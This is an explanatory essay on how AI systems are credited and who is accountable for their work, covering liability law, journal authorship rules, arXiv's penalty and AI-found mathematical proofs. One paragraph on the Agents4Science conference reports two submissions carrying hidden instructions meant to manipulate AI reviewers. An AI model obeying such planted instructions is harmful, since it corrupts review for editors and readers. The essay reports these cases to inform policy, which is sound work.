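# Crediting AI systems in professional work: tool, subcontractor or contributor

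## Credit, responsibility and the three models

Crediting an AI system means stating publicly that it produced part of a piece of work. The question of credit comes up wherever people deliver work under their own names, as in scientific papers, legal briefs, audits, consultants' reports and computer programs. A harder question is who answers for the work if the AI's part is wrong. Journals, courts, professional bodies and software projects have each written their own rules on both, and the rules don't all agree.

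Suppose an engineer owes a client a report on a chemical in the groundwater under a site. An AI agent (software that carries out long, multi-step tasks mostly unattended) drafts half of it, and the engineer checks and corrects that half. The engineer could then put only their own name on the title page, add a note that an AI system drafted the background chapters, or list the system next to their name, as they would a colleague.

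The US National Society of Professional Engineers has published an ethics case very close to this one. In NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, "Engineer A" no longer has the help of a retired mentor who used to improve the drafts, so the engineer enters the client's information into AI software, which drafts the report. Engineer A checks the key facts against journal articles, adjusts some wording, and seals the report without mentioning the software. The client finds the introduction oddly polished and remarks that the report reads as if it had two authors. The society's Board of Ethical Review concluded that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though it advised engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. In its reasoning, however, the board cited a rule about giving credit "to those to whom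 credit is due" as a reason for disclosure. Crediting someone is different from disclosing something, and it helps to separate the two before looking at more cases.

### What a credit line does

A name on a title page rewards whoever did the work. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* (Kiermer, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes authorship as a central unit of recognition and career progression. A credit line also tells readers how the work came about. Someone who knows that a company's employee wrote an analysis can allow for the company's interests. Finally, it tells readers whom to contact when something is wrong. When a client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features in design documents that Engineer A had delivered, made with AI drafting tools, the client knew to send them back to Engineer A.

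How much responsibility comes with credit depends on the kind of work. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) links the older legal idea of an author to individual labour and originality, which is roughly what the title page of a novel records. In non-fiction, credit also carries responsibility. The Society of Professional Journalists' code of ethics begins with responsibility for accuracy, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, expects every author of a paper to take equal responsibility for it.

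One name usually serves all these purposes at once, so people rarely notice that they are separate. But a name can easily serve some of them without the others. A head of department whose name goes on a paper they had no part in (a "gift" author) collects the reward but can't explain the work. A hidden writer does the work, but readers can't question that writer or see whose interests the writer serves. Kiermer and colleagues condemn both practices because, in their view, "credit entails accountability and accountability entails credit". This is a claim about how authorship ought to work, and many universities leave it out of their guidelines. A 2024 search of the websites of 146 US research universities found authorship guidelines at 145 of them, and 61 of those guidelines linked credit to accountability.

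AI creates new ways for the jobs to separate. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) describes a peer reviewer, a researcher who assesses other researchers' papers, submitting objections that a model generated and that the reviewer couldn't defend. The reviewer is still the person to contact about the objections, but can't answer for them. Ye's other example comes from an interview study of Chinese newsrooms. Journalists there used generative AI widely for drafting, summarising and translation, but often didn't want to discuss it, because colleagues might take it for laziness or weak editing. Even if these journalists understood and stood behind every word, being open about how they worked threatened their professional credit.

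### Credit, disclosure, accountability, liability

Credit is public recognition that someone or something produced part of a work. For example, the engineer's name on the cover is credit that the engineer can show to the next client.

Disclosure means stating that someone used an AI system and what they used it for. A footnote saying that an AI system drafted chapters 1 to 3 is disclosure, and it need not credit the system.

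Accountability is the duty to explain a work, correct it, and accept sanctions when it is wrong. If a contamination figure in the report is out by a factor of ten, the accountable engineer is the one who has to explain the figure and issue a corrected version.

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or accept a penalty. If the neighbours fall ill after drinking from a well that the report wrongly called safe, and a court orders the engineer's firm to compensate them, the firm is liable.

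The last two are the easiest to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook answerability. The political scientist Mark Bovens gives a more exact definition of accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt for computing in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. For Bovens, accountability exists when one party has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to another, which he calls a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the accountable party may face sanctions. Cooper and colleagues read this definition as leaving four things to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances.

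The forum can be a court, a client, a professional society or a journalist, and the sanction needn't be money. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning barred reviewers on one of its two tracks from using language models and used hidden prompts to find possible violations. Ye reports that it then rejected hundreds of submissions connected with suspect reviews.

Liability can also exist with very little accountability. An insurer can settle the neighbours' claim without anyone explaining where the wrong figure came from. Cooper and colleagues note that rules may designate a party as accountable or liable because it has the money to pay, even if it did not directly cause the harm. They also revive the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's older complaint about "ownership without liability", in which software companies own their products but use terms of service to disclaim responsibility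 for them.

Disclosure alone doesn't create accountability. Ye argues that even a full provenance record, a stored account of the people, tools and components that produced a work, can show where a judgement came from but not whether any person has made that judgement their own.

### Four questions and three models

To compare how different fields treat AI systems, it helps to ask whether the credit line names the AI, whether someone must tell the client or other recipient that AI was used, who must check the work, and who pays if it is wrong.

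Three broad approaches to crediting AI systems are common. Under the tool model, people treat the system as an instrument. Under the subcontractor model, they treat it as an outside party that does part of the job. Under the contributor model, which has two forms, they name it in the credit line as a source of the work.

| Model | Does the credit line name the AI? | Must someone tell the client? | Who must check? | Who pays? |
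|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | No | Not necessarily | The person who used it | That person or their firm |
| Subcontractor | Usually not | Often, depending on the contract or professional rules | The main contractor, who supervises the work | The main contractor, as far as the client is concerned |
| Contributor, as author | Yes, among the authors | The credit line does it | In principle every author, the AI included | In principle the authors together; in practice the humans |
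| Contributor, as named contributor | Yes, but not as an author | The credit line does it | The human authors | The human authors or their firm |

Checking often ends in a sign-off, such as Engineer A's seal. A sign-off is a named person's formal statement that they have checked the work or have the right to submit it, and that they accept responsibility for it.

The tool and subcontractor models both hold the professional responsible for the work, but they differ over what the client is told and what counts as checking. Someone who uses a tool has to choose a suitable one and use it competently, whereas someone who hires a subcontractor has to supervise the work itself. Real rules often mix the two models, as the English legal guidance described below does.

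### Handing over the task without handing over the duty

The user of a tool is liable for harm done with it because the tool can't be sued. Holding the user liable under the subcontractor model needs more explanation, because the ordinary rule for contractors is the opposite. An independent contractor does a job for someone who does not control how it is done. The Ninth Circuit's *Independent Contractor—Definition*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, says that whoever hires an independent contractor is not liable to others for what the contractor does. An employer, by contrast, is liable for employees' wrongs even when the employer did nothing wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. A comment under the instruction names an exception to the contractor rule, the non-delegable duty.

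The term "non-delegable duty" is a little misleading, because the person who has the duty may delegate the task but must still ensure that someone does it carefully.

*Woodland v Essex County Council*, decided by the UK Supreme Court in 2013, concerned a ten-year-old who got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in July 2000 and suffered a serious brain injury. An independent contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, so under the ordinary rule the education authority would not have been liable for any negligence on their part. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, asked whether the authority had to be careful only in what it did through its own employees, or also had to ensure that anyone it brought in was careful. The court decided that it owed the wider duty.

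Lord Sumption identified three features of such duties. They arise from a relationship that exists before anything goes wrong. They require the defendant to protect particular people against particular risks, not merely to avoid careless acts. And they are personal to the defendant, so that handing over the work "makes no difference to his legal responsibility". He compared this to an ordinary contract, where someone who agrees to do a job normally promises careful work by whoever ends up doing it. He also quoted Lord Blackburn, who said in an 1881 speech that the hirer may get the contractor to promise reimbursement, but the injured person can still claim against the hirer.

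The rule exists partly to make sure there is a defendant who can afford to pay, according to court decisions cited in another jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3713. Nondelegable Duty* (2025). Hospitals are a standard example. A hospital answers for the negligence of those who provide health care in its name, whether or not it employs them, according to the Australian Treasury's *Non-Delegable Duties and Vicarious Liability* (2019). In the High Court of Australia's *Pafburn Pty Ltd v The Owners* (2024), a building developer and a head contractor also failed to limit their liability by pointing to other people's careless work.

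How far the idea extends is contested. *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort* finds few difficulties in contract law but calls the question "vexed" in tort, the law of wrongs between people who may have no contract, and argues that analogies with contract don't solve it. In the case of the groundwater report, the client can rely on its contract, but the neighbours with the well have none. Unless they can show that the engineer was personally careless, for example in checking the draft, their claim depends on the unsettled question in tort.

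In 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of English legal experts, considered whether these rules apply when the "contractor" is software. Its *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is guidance that binds no court, and few cases have tested it. As the barrister Anirudh Mandagere explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026), the Taskforce starts from the fact that an AI system is not a legal person. Nobody can be vicariously liable for it, because vicarious liability means answering for another person's wrong. A non-delegable duty avoids this obstacle because it belongs to the defendant from the start. A hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool therefore can't defeat a patient's claim by blaming the developer. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) adds that the trust may then seek a contribution from the developer,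 so in practice the developer's financial position is like that of a human subcontractor.

It looks less settled whether someone who owes such a duty is liable when AI did the work and no human was careless. Another firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), says they are likely to be liable even if they weren't negligent in allowing the use of AI. But in the traditional cases some human was careless, and California's jurors must find that the third party did something wrong. Software can't be negligent, so a court would have to decide what standard its output must meet, presumably by asking what a careful person would have produced. The Law Gazette also reported the Taskforce's concern that "liability gaps" may emerge where claimants can't prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

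For most professionals the duty of reasonable care will matter more, and the guidance on it mixes the tool and subcontractor models. The Taskforce treats AI like any other tool a professional might use, but it also expects professionals to do due diligence on the system, oversee its output and be open with clients, as they would when using a subcontractor. In Mandagere's summary, a lawyer who uses AI to assess a claim's prospects without telling the client is probably in breach of duty, and telling the client doesn't excuse a failure to take reasonable care.

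### Author or named contributor

An AI system can neither pay nor appear in court as a party, so the form of the contributor model matters a great deal. A full author normally has duties as well as reward, whereas a named contributor gets a line describing what it did, and the human authors keep all the duties.

Medical publishing had a similar argument about crediting people in the late 1990s. *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms* recounts how Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed replacing authors with contributors, along with guarantors who had overseen and double-checked the whole paper. Each contributor still had to agree to take responsibility for their own part. An AI system can't make a binding agreement of that kind, so naming one as a contributor uses Rennie's label without the commitment he required. The non-author contributors whom papers thank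 in their acknowledgements may be a closer precedent. That recognition is limited. Kiermer and colleagues point out that no robust mechanism makes hiring and promotion committees take contributors into account.

In everyday speech, people blur the two forms. One participant in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), a study of AI-assisted product work, said "We should treat AI like a co-author" and explained that this meant recording the prompts, noting where the AI was used and documenting the edits. These are disclosure and provenance practices, which don't require naming the AI as an author. Scientific journals use the word more strictly. In the survey by Kiermer and colleagues, every journal with a policy on the matter refused to accept AI tools as authors because the tools cannot be accountable, and the journals that allowed their use required authors to disclose how they had used them.

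## Scientific journals: the rule against AI authors

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months several papers in scientific journals named it as a co-author. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) recall in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that they and others objected at the time that this went against established research norms. Most journals and publishers soon agreed. On 13 February 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors on misconduct, joined the World Association of Medical Editors and the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, in ruling out AI authors. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) did the same in April.

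Editors could answer quickly because medical journals already had a definition of an author, and a chatbot didn't fit it.

### Testing an AI system on the four criteria

The definition comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Under the ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who has done all of the following:

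1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approved the final version;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone properly investigates and resolves questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

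Anyone who meets all four should be an author, and anyone who meets fewer belongs in the acknowledgements.

An AI agent can meet the first criterion. Resnik and colleagues, who oppose AI authorship, accept that such agents can develop hypotheses, conduct experiments and write reports. The second criterion is no harder to meet, since a language model can draft or criticise a manuscript.

The third is less clear. Someone can show an agent the final version and ask whether it approves, and the agent will produce an answer. Resnik and colleagues argue that this isn't valid consent, because only an autonomous moral agent, choosing on the basis of its own values, can consent to publication. A more practical problem is that approval counts only if the approver could have withheld it, and a researcher who gets a "no" from a model can open a new session and ask again. That doesn't work with a human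 colleague. If the other authors want to remove a colleague after submission, the ICMJE expects the journal to get a signed statement from every author, including the one being removed.

An AI system fails the fourth criterion, which is the ICMJE's stated reason for excluding chatbots. A model with access to the project's files could probably answer a reader's question about a regression faster than a professor who has forgotten the details, but it can't commit to doing so next year. Its maker may have withdrawn it by then, a new session won't remember the project unless someone has kept the records, and the journal has no penalty that would matter to it.

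The ICMJE also says that nobody should use the criteria to exclude colleagues who deserve authorship, so everyone who meets the first criterion must get a chance to meet the second and third. An AI system could have that chance and still fail the fourth. So the case against AI authors depends mostly on accountability, and much less on the quality of the AI's work.

### What authors must disclose

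In January 2026 the ICMJE added a separate section on AI, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). The section applies to editors and reviewers as well as authors. Under its guidance, authors should not list or cite an AI system as an author. Humans have to find and cite the proper sources, get permissions, and make sure that AI-generated passages contain no plagiarism. Without the authors' explicit agreement, editors and reviewers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't assure confidentiality. Anyone who uses AI at any stage should disclose which tool they used and what for.

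Authors are instructed to describe the AI's help in both the cover letter and the paper. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgements, while data collection, analysis and figure generation go in the methods section. Under the ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals may in some circumstances treat failure to disclose AI use as misconduct. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's revised guidelines include undisclosed AI involvement among the forms of misrepresentation for which they recommend retraction.

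The ACM started with the same position and has since changed it. Under the policy that ACM (2023) adopted, an author must be an identifiable human being, must have made substantial intellectual contributions, and must take full responsibility for everything in the published work. Authors may use pen names if the ACM has their accurate contact details. According to ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, generative AI tools can't be authors "under any conditions". Authors who used AI to create content had to disclose it, except for spelling and grammar checkers.

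By June 2026 the ACM had kept the criteria but dropped part of the disclosure rule. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, a page for authors at an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the new text. Authors no longer have to disclose AI help with writing, but they must still describe in detail, in the methods section, any AI they used in the research itself, including for code, data and charts. All named authors are responsible for problematic content, whatever its source, and the ACM may reject a paper or retract it after publication.

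Suppose a researcher has a chatbot draft the discussion section of a paper and write its analysis code. A medical journal that follows the ICMJE requires the researcher to disclose both. An ACM conference requires the researcher to disclose only the code, even though the ACM is a member of COPE, which expects authors to disclose AI they used in writing.

Some people think the ACM should have gone further. In *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a general co-chair of the ACM's 2027 conference on recommender systems argues for abolishing special disclosure of AI. A sentence like "We used ChatGPT to improve the writing" doesn't tell readers whether the chatbot removed typos or invented a citation, and authors may not even know that their code editor or reference manager contains AI. On this view, it would help to have a provenance record with the prompts, failed runs, discarded results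 and code changes. The co-chair works on automating research, so is hardly neutral, and mentions at the end of the post that an AI wrote most of it.

The argument is persuasive for the research steps, where a log is more useful to a reader than a sentence. It works less well for writing meant to express the author's own judgement. The JAMA Network updated its guidance in August 2026, and RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) lists among the new rules that authors should not use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the guidance repeats that authors are responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit. For opinion pieces, JAMA also wants the opinion to come from a person.

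### Contributors, guarantors and CRediT

Some journals now combine authorship with a version of Rennie's 1997 scheme of contributors and guarantors. Under BMJ's *Authorship and contributorship*, a paper opens with a byline of people who meet all four ICMJE criteria and ends with a statement of who did what, which may include people who aren't authors. Many journals use CRediT (Contributor Roles Taxonomy) for such statements, a standard list of fourteen roles including conceptualisation, formal analysis, software, visualisation, supervision, funding acquisition and writing the original draft.

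If CRediT is only a list of tasks, an AI system could fill several of its roles today, such as writing software, running a formal analysis and drafting text. Supervision would be harder to fill because it includes responsibility for how the research goes. The ACM already prefers CRediT roles for acknowledging contributors who don't qualify as authors, though it intends this for people.

The acknowledgements of *ACORN* (2026), a checklist for reporting the use of AI "co-scientists", come close to giving an AI such an entry. They name a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, with version numbers. The agent drafted the checklist items from the authors' input, wrote the software and website, mapped publishers' AI policies to the checklist and made the overview figure. The authors read all its outputs and take full responsibility. The author contributions section lists only the humans' initials.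 Most of the acknowledgement is disclosure, because it helps readers judge the work. But it also records that the agent came up with the acronym ACORN, which looks like credit because no one needs that information to check or reproduce the work.

An entry of this kind lacks the commitment that Rennie's contributors would have made for their own parts, but a human could supply it. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to oversee the AI-assisted contributions and take responsibility for their integrity. They worry that heavy reliance on AI may leave no human clearly responsible when errors cause harm, which The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* calls a "responsibility gap". A guarantor would close this gap only if that person understood the AI's work and had the authority to delay the paper. A team could easily give the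 job to its most junior member, who would then take the blame for an analysis that nobody had checked.

As another way to track what AI systems did, Resnik and colleagues suggest giving each research agent a unique identifier, like a researcher's ORCID number, and including it in every paper the agent helped produce. They compare the identifier to the serial number on an electron microscope, and it wouldn't make the agent an author. If an agent turned out to produce a particular kind of error, others could find the affected papers. But agents change with every update, so someone would have to decide when an updated agent counts as a new one.

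### The accountability argument

The argument against AI authors is that every author must be able to answer for the paper, and an AI system can't answer for anything. If both premises are true, an AI system can't be an author.

Resnik and colleagues defend the second premise with an account of moral responsibility. To be morally responsible for something, one must have caused it, have had a duty concerning it, and be a moral agent, a being to whom we ascribe duties. When a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the child causes the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible. Like the child, a research agent causes things to happen, but on their view it doesn't understand duties and has no motivation of its own to fulfil them. They think current systems lack the properties necessary for moral agency, such as consciousness, a personal history, and emotions like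 guilt. They concede that this is controversial and that some philosophers already grant AI systems a degree of moral agency, and they don't claim that AI could never qualify.

An editor can accept the second premise without settling any of this. Accountability in Bovens's sense depends on sanctions, and a year's ban from a journal would hurt a researcher but not a model. A commenter on Michael Harris's *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner, argued similarly that holding software accountable makes no sense while accountability can make no difference to it. COPE adds that an AI system is not a legal entity, so it can't declare whether it has conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. Legislators could grant AI systems legal status, but Resnik and colleagues reply that this would not make them morally responsible. They add that the law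 may change slowly anyway, since corporations have had legal rights for over 130 years and still can't be inventors under US patent law.

The first premise is weaker than it looks. When a result turns out to be irreproducible, or regulators approve a medical product because of a flawed analysis, someone has to answer for it. This is a good reason for every paper to have at least one accountable person, but it doesn't show that every listed author must be one.

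The ACM lets authors who met its criteria but died before publication stay on the byline if the estate or next of kin agrees. Since a dead author can't explain a figure or issue a correction, the ACM doesn't require every author to be able to answer questions after publication. It seems to care whether the person could take on the responsibility while doing the work, which an AI system never could. According to SIGCHI's *ACM Publications Policy*, guidance for the ACM's conferences on human-computer interaction, the ACM's rules also exclude other non-human authors, such as a "sentient landscape", and communities named as a collective.

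The ICMJE expects each named author in a large consortium to meet all four authorship criteria and to have full confidence in the accuracy and integrity of the others' work. This is hard to believe when a paper has hundreds of authors from different disciplines. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* concedes that the criteria are not always practical and that papers often include "honorary" authors who don't meet them. In practice, each member of a consortium answers for one part and knows whom to ask about the rest, and the ICMJE does expect authors to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts. This wouldn't work with an AI co-author. If the AI had done the statistics, a reader with a question about them would be directed to an author that can't take responsibility, and would then have to ask the human authors.

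That would not be so if a human had promised to answer for the AI's part, as another reader of the same blog proposed. The reader argued that because the ACM already makes every human author responsible for the whole paper, it could list the AI as a co-author with no responsibility of its own, and the humans would still answer for everything. Resnik and colleagues discuss a similar proposal, whose supporters argue that no one can reliably tell human text from AI text, so the rules should concern who answers for a text rather than who produced it. Resnik's group replies that authorship rules have always been hard to enforce, and that this never made hidden or honorary authors acceptable. Their reply addresses enforcement, but not the case of a human who openly vouches for a named AI.

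Pennock gives a better reply in *AI and Responsible Authorship*. He holds that scientific authorship is less about writing the text than about authorising the paper as a fair representation of the evidence. If so, the person who vouches for the AI's work, not the AI, does the authorising. Readers also benefit when every name on a byline means the same thing, but this defends a convention, which journals could change by marking the AI's name with an asterisk. The accountability argument proves only that an AI system can't be the sole author. Keeping it off a byline that includes humans is a choice. Given what I think a byline is for, that choice is sensible only if the paper tells readers what the AI did.

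The convention works least well when the AI does nearly everything. Suppose an agent designs a study, runs it and writes the paper, and a researcher reads the draft and suggests small changes. The researcher probably fails the ICMJE's first criterion and the agent fails the fourth, so the paper has no eligible author. Resnik and colleagues answer that the researcher should have contributed more from the start. As a fallback, the researcher could audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce the experiment, though they admit this is less than ideal. Their answer at least requires a human to do some checking before claiming the byline.

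They also say that this human must afterwards answer questions, share data and code, correct or retract the paper, and respond to allegations of misconduct, even if the agent fabricated the data. This is stricter than the usual treatment of heads of laboratories, whom people don't normally hold fully responsible for a student's misconduct. They accept this because otherwise nobody would be responsible. The US federal definition of misconduct includes reckless acts, and they consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing the output. For credit, they treat the agent as a tool, like a scanning electron microscope, but they advise scientists to supervise it as if it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, which is closer to the subcontractor model.

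### A conference that required AI first authors

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI ran Agents4Science, a conference that required each paper's first author to be an AI system and allowed humans as co-authors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) calls it the first venue to both allow and require AI authorship. That paper describes an AI system whose developers submitted its output to the conference.

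*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, reports the results. The AI was supposed to have contributed substantially to planning, carrying out and writing up the research. Each submission included one checklist on methods and ethics and another on how much the AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. The organisers rejected 62 of the 315 submissions as incomplete. Three language models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) reviewed the other 253, and a human expert also read the 79 with the best scores. The organisers accepted 48.

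In 23.3% of the complete submissions, about 59 papers, the humans reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage. It is hard to see how anyone could have met the ICMJE's first criterion with so small a share, so these are real cases of the "no eligible author" problem. Among accepted papers the figure was 14.9%. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more human input. They may be right, but the difference is between about seven papers and an expected eleven, which could easily be chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage hardly differed, at 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances. All these figures are the human co-authors' own estimates. *The Denario project* (2025), whose own entry was accepted, counts five fully AI-generated papers among the 48 accepted.

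An automated checker searched the web for every reference in every submission, and only 111 papers (44%) had none flagged. Some flagged references may be real works that the checker missed, but the human co-authors also complained about bad references, and one wrote that a high proportion were invented or only loosely relevant. The organisers posted public notices on the papers concerned. They also found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and accepted neither.

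The AI reviewers caught real errors. All three flagged that one paper named different genes as its top biomarker in different places. Their quality scores differed considerably, though, with GPT-5 averaging 2.30 out of 6 and Gemini 4.23. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the experiments that worked.

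The conference probably got more candid accounts of AI use than an ordinary journal would, since nobody had a reason to play it down. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a similar checklist. But listing the AI as first author didn't give it any of an author's duties. Because of the invented references, the organisers concluded that human co-authors need to check references carefully.

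Similar work can also be credited differently. The developers of *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a system that automates parts of research, used it to help produce a paper for ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. They checked and edited the manuscript, which passed peer review. They describe the system as a tool and say that the human authors remain responsible for the methods, claims, authorship and disclosure.

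### arXiv's penalty for unchecked output

Many researchers post their papers on the website arXiv before submitting them to a journal for peer review. In January 2023, arXiv told authors not to list generative AI tools as authors and reminded them that all who sign a paper take full responsibility for its content, regardless of how they produced it.

In May 2026 arXiv attached a penalty to that responsibility. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output. According to The Next Web, a moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it. Invented references count as evidence, as does a leftover chatbot note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Authors may still use AI for drafting, editing and analysis.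 Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, notes that Dietterich announced the policy in a thread on X and not on arXiv's site. Tay also reports that after the ban arXiv will take an author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier (2026) a slightly milder account in July, saying that the peer-review requirement applies in "a number of cases" and that arXiv typically lifts the requirement after three papers that meet it.

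arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to be on the paper. If someone in a collaboration of thousands posts a bad manuscript without clearance, arXiv won't suspend everyone. It leaves the collaboration to identify and punish the culprit, though it may suspend that person too. This is roughly how accountability works in a consortium, and it depends on there being a person at the end of the search.

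Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, as Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The standard of proof also limits which violations the ban can cover. It is easy to prove that a cited paper doesn't exist, but much harder to prove that an author never checked an AI's statistical analysis when the wrong answer looks plausible.

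## Mathematics in 2026: who signs a proof found by an AI system

Mathematicians can often tell whether a plausible piece of AI work is wrong, which arXiv's moderators can't. If someone writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer can check that every step follows from earlier ones. Readers then don't have to trust anyone's care or honesty to know the theorem is true. In 2026 AI systems found many important proofs, often with Lean versions, and the companies and mathematicians who released them had to decide whose name to put on them.

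### The year's bylines

There was no common practice, even within one company.

| Month | Result | Named as its source | Who checked it or vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | "OpenAI" | OpenAI |
| August | Ten results, including sphere packing and non-sofic groups | OpenAI's model Astra | OpenAI |
| August | A better bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function | Claude | Two Anthropic mathematicians |
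| October | 722 manuscripts on open problems | An unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge, with Claude | Alpöge, and outsiders who re-ran the Lean check |
| December | Invariant subspace problem | "Claude, Anthropic" | Anthropic researchers, and outsiders who re-ran the Lean check |

The May result concerned a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, pointed out in the post *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) that the author line reads only "OpenAI". Gasarch had earlier named the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result.

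In August OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, with generating the mathematical arguments, using about $2,000 worth of computation in total. People prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which then translated each argument into Lean. In October OpenAI posted 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, and Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error.

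The Riemann hypothesis proof has no conventional title page, so other people have had to decide how to credit it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it on 20 November as 175,187 Lean files with a short note, and promised a fuller write-up. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the two names equal weight. ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credits the employee and calls Claude a tool that helped him. By Alpöge's own account, he brought the starting ideas and steered the early work, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, so both credits are incomplete.

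The December paper is the clearest case of the contributor model, in its stronger form. It answers an old question about Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary geometry, by constructing in five pages a bounded linear operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero subspace and the whole space. The author line reads "Claude, Anthropic", according to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. According to a closing note in the paper, an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording.

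### The Leiden Declaration and OpenAI's answer

Mathematicians had already opposed bylines like these. On 2 June a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in Leiden the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Its drafters want results to continue to have specific authors, who take credit for a discovery and responsibility for its correctness. They conclude that credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems". Under the declaration, the human authors alone answer for the arguments and for whether the citations are complete and accurate. They should also describe the software they used in a separate section, and if they can't trace an idea to its source, they should say so in the paper.

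In its August release, OpenAI said it deeply respected the declaration's signatories but disagreed with them. It argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent what the system did and what human intellectual work is. The company took responsibility for the correctness of the ten results but credited the mathematics to its system.

OpenAI and the Leiden group agree that software can't answer for a proof. They disagree about credit and, less visibly, about what responsibility for a proof includes. OpenAI's statement covered correctness, while the declaration also makes the human authors responsible for the citations, a difference that mattered a good deal within days.

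### Is a human byline dishonest?

OpenAI's honesty argument depends on how readers interpret a byline. Most readers assume that the people named on a proof thought of it. If a model thought of it, the byline misleads them, as a gift author's name does.

The zeta function result is a good test of this argument. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the zeros that determine the distribution of the primes all lie on one vertical line. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, prompted an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at proving it. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical tests and refereed each other's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but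 it raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, then studied and validated the paper.

If Sumner had signed that paper as its only author, anyone who hired him as a number theorist would have had reason to complain. So OpenAI is right that a human name can mislead, but that doesn't mean the system's name should replace it. A paper could state on its first page that a model found the proof, then name the people who have checked it and will answer questions about it. That would be just as honest, and readers would know whom to contact.

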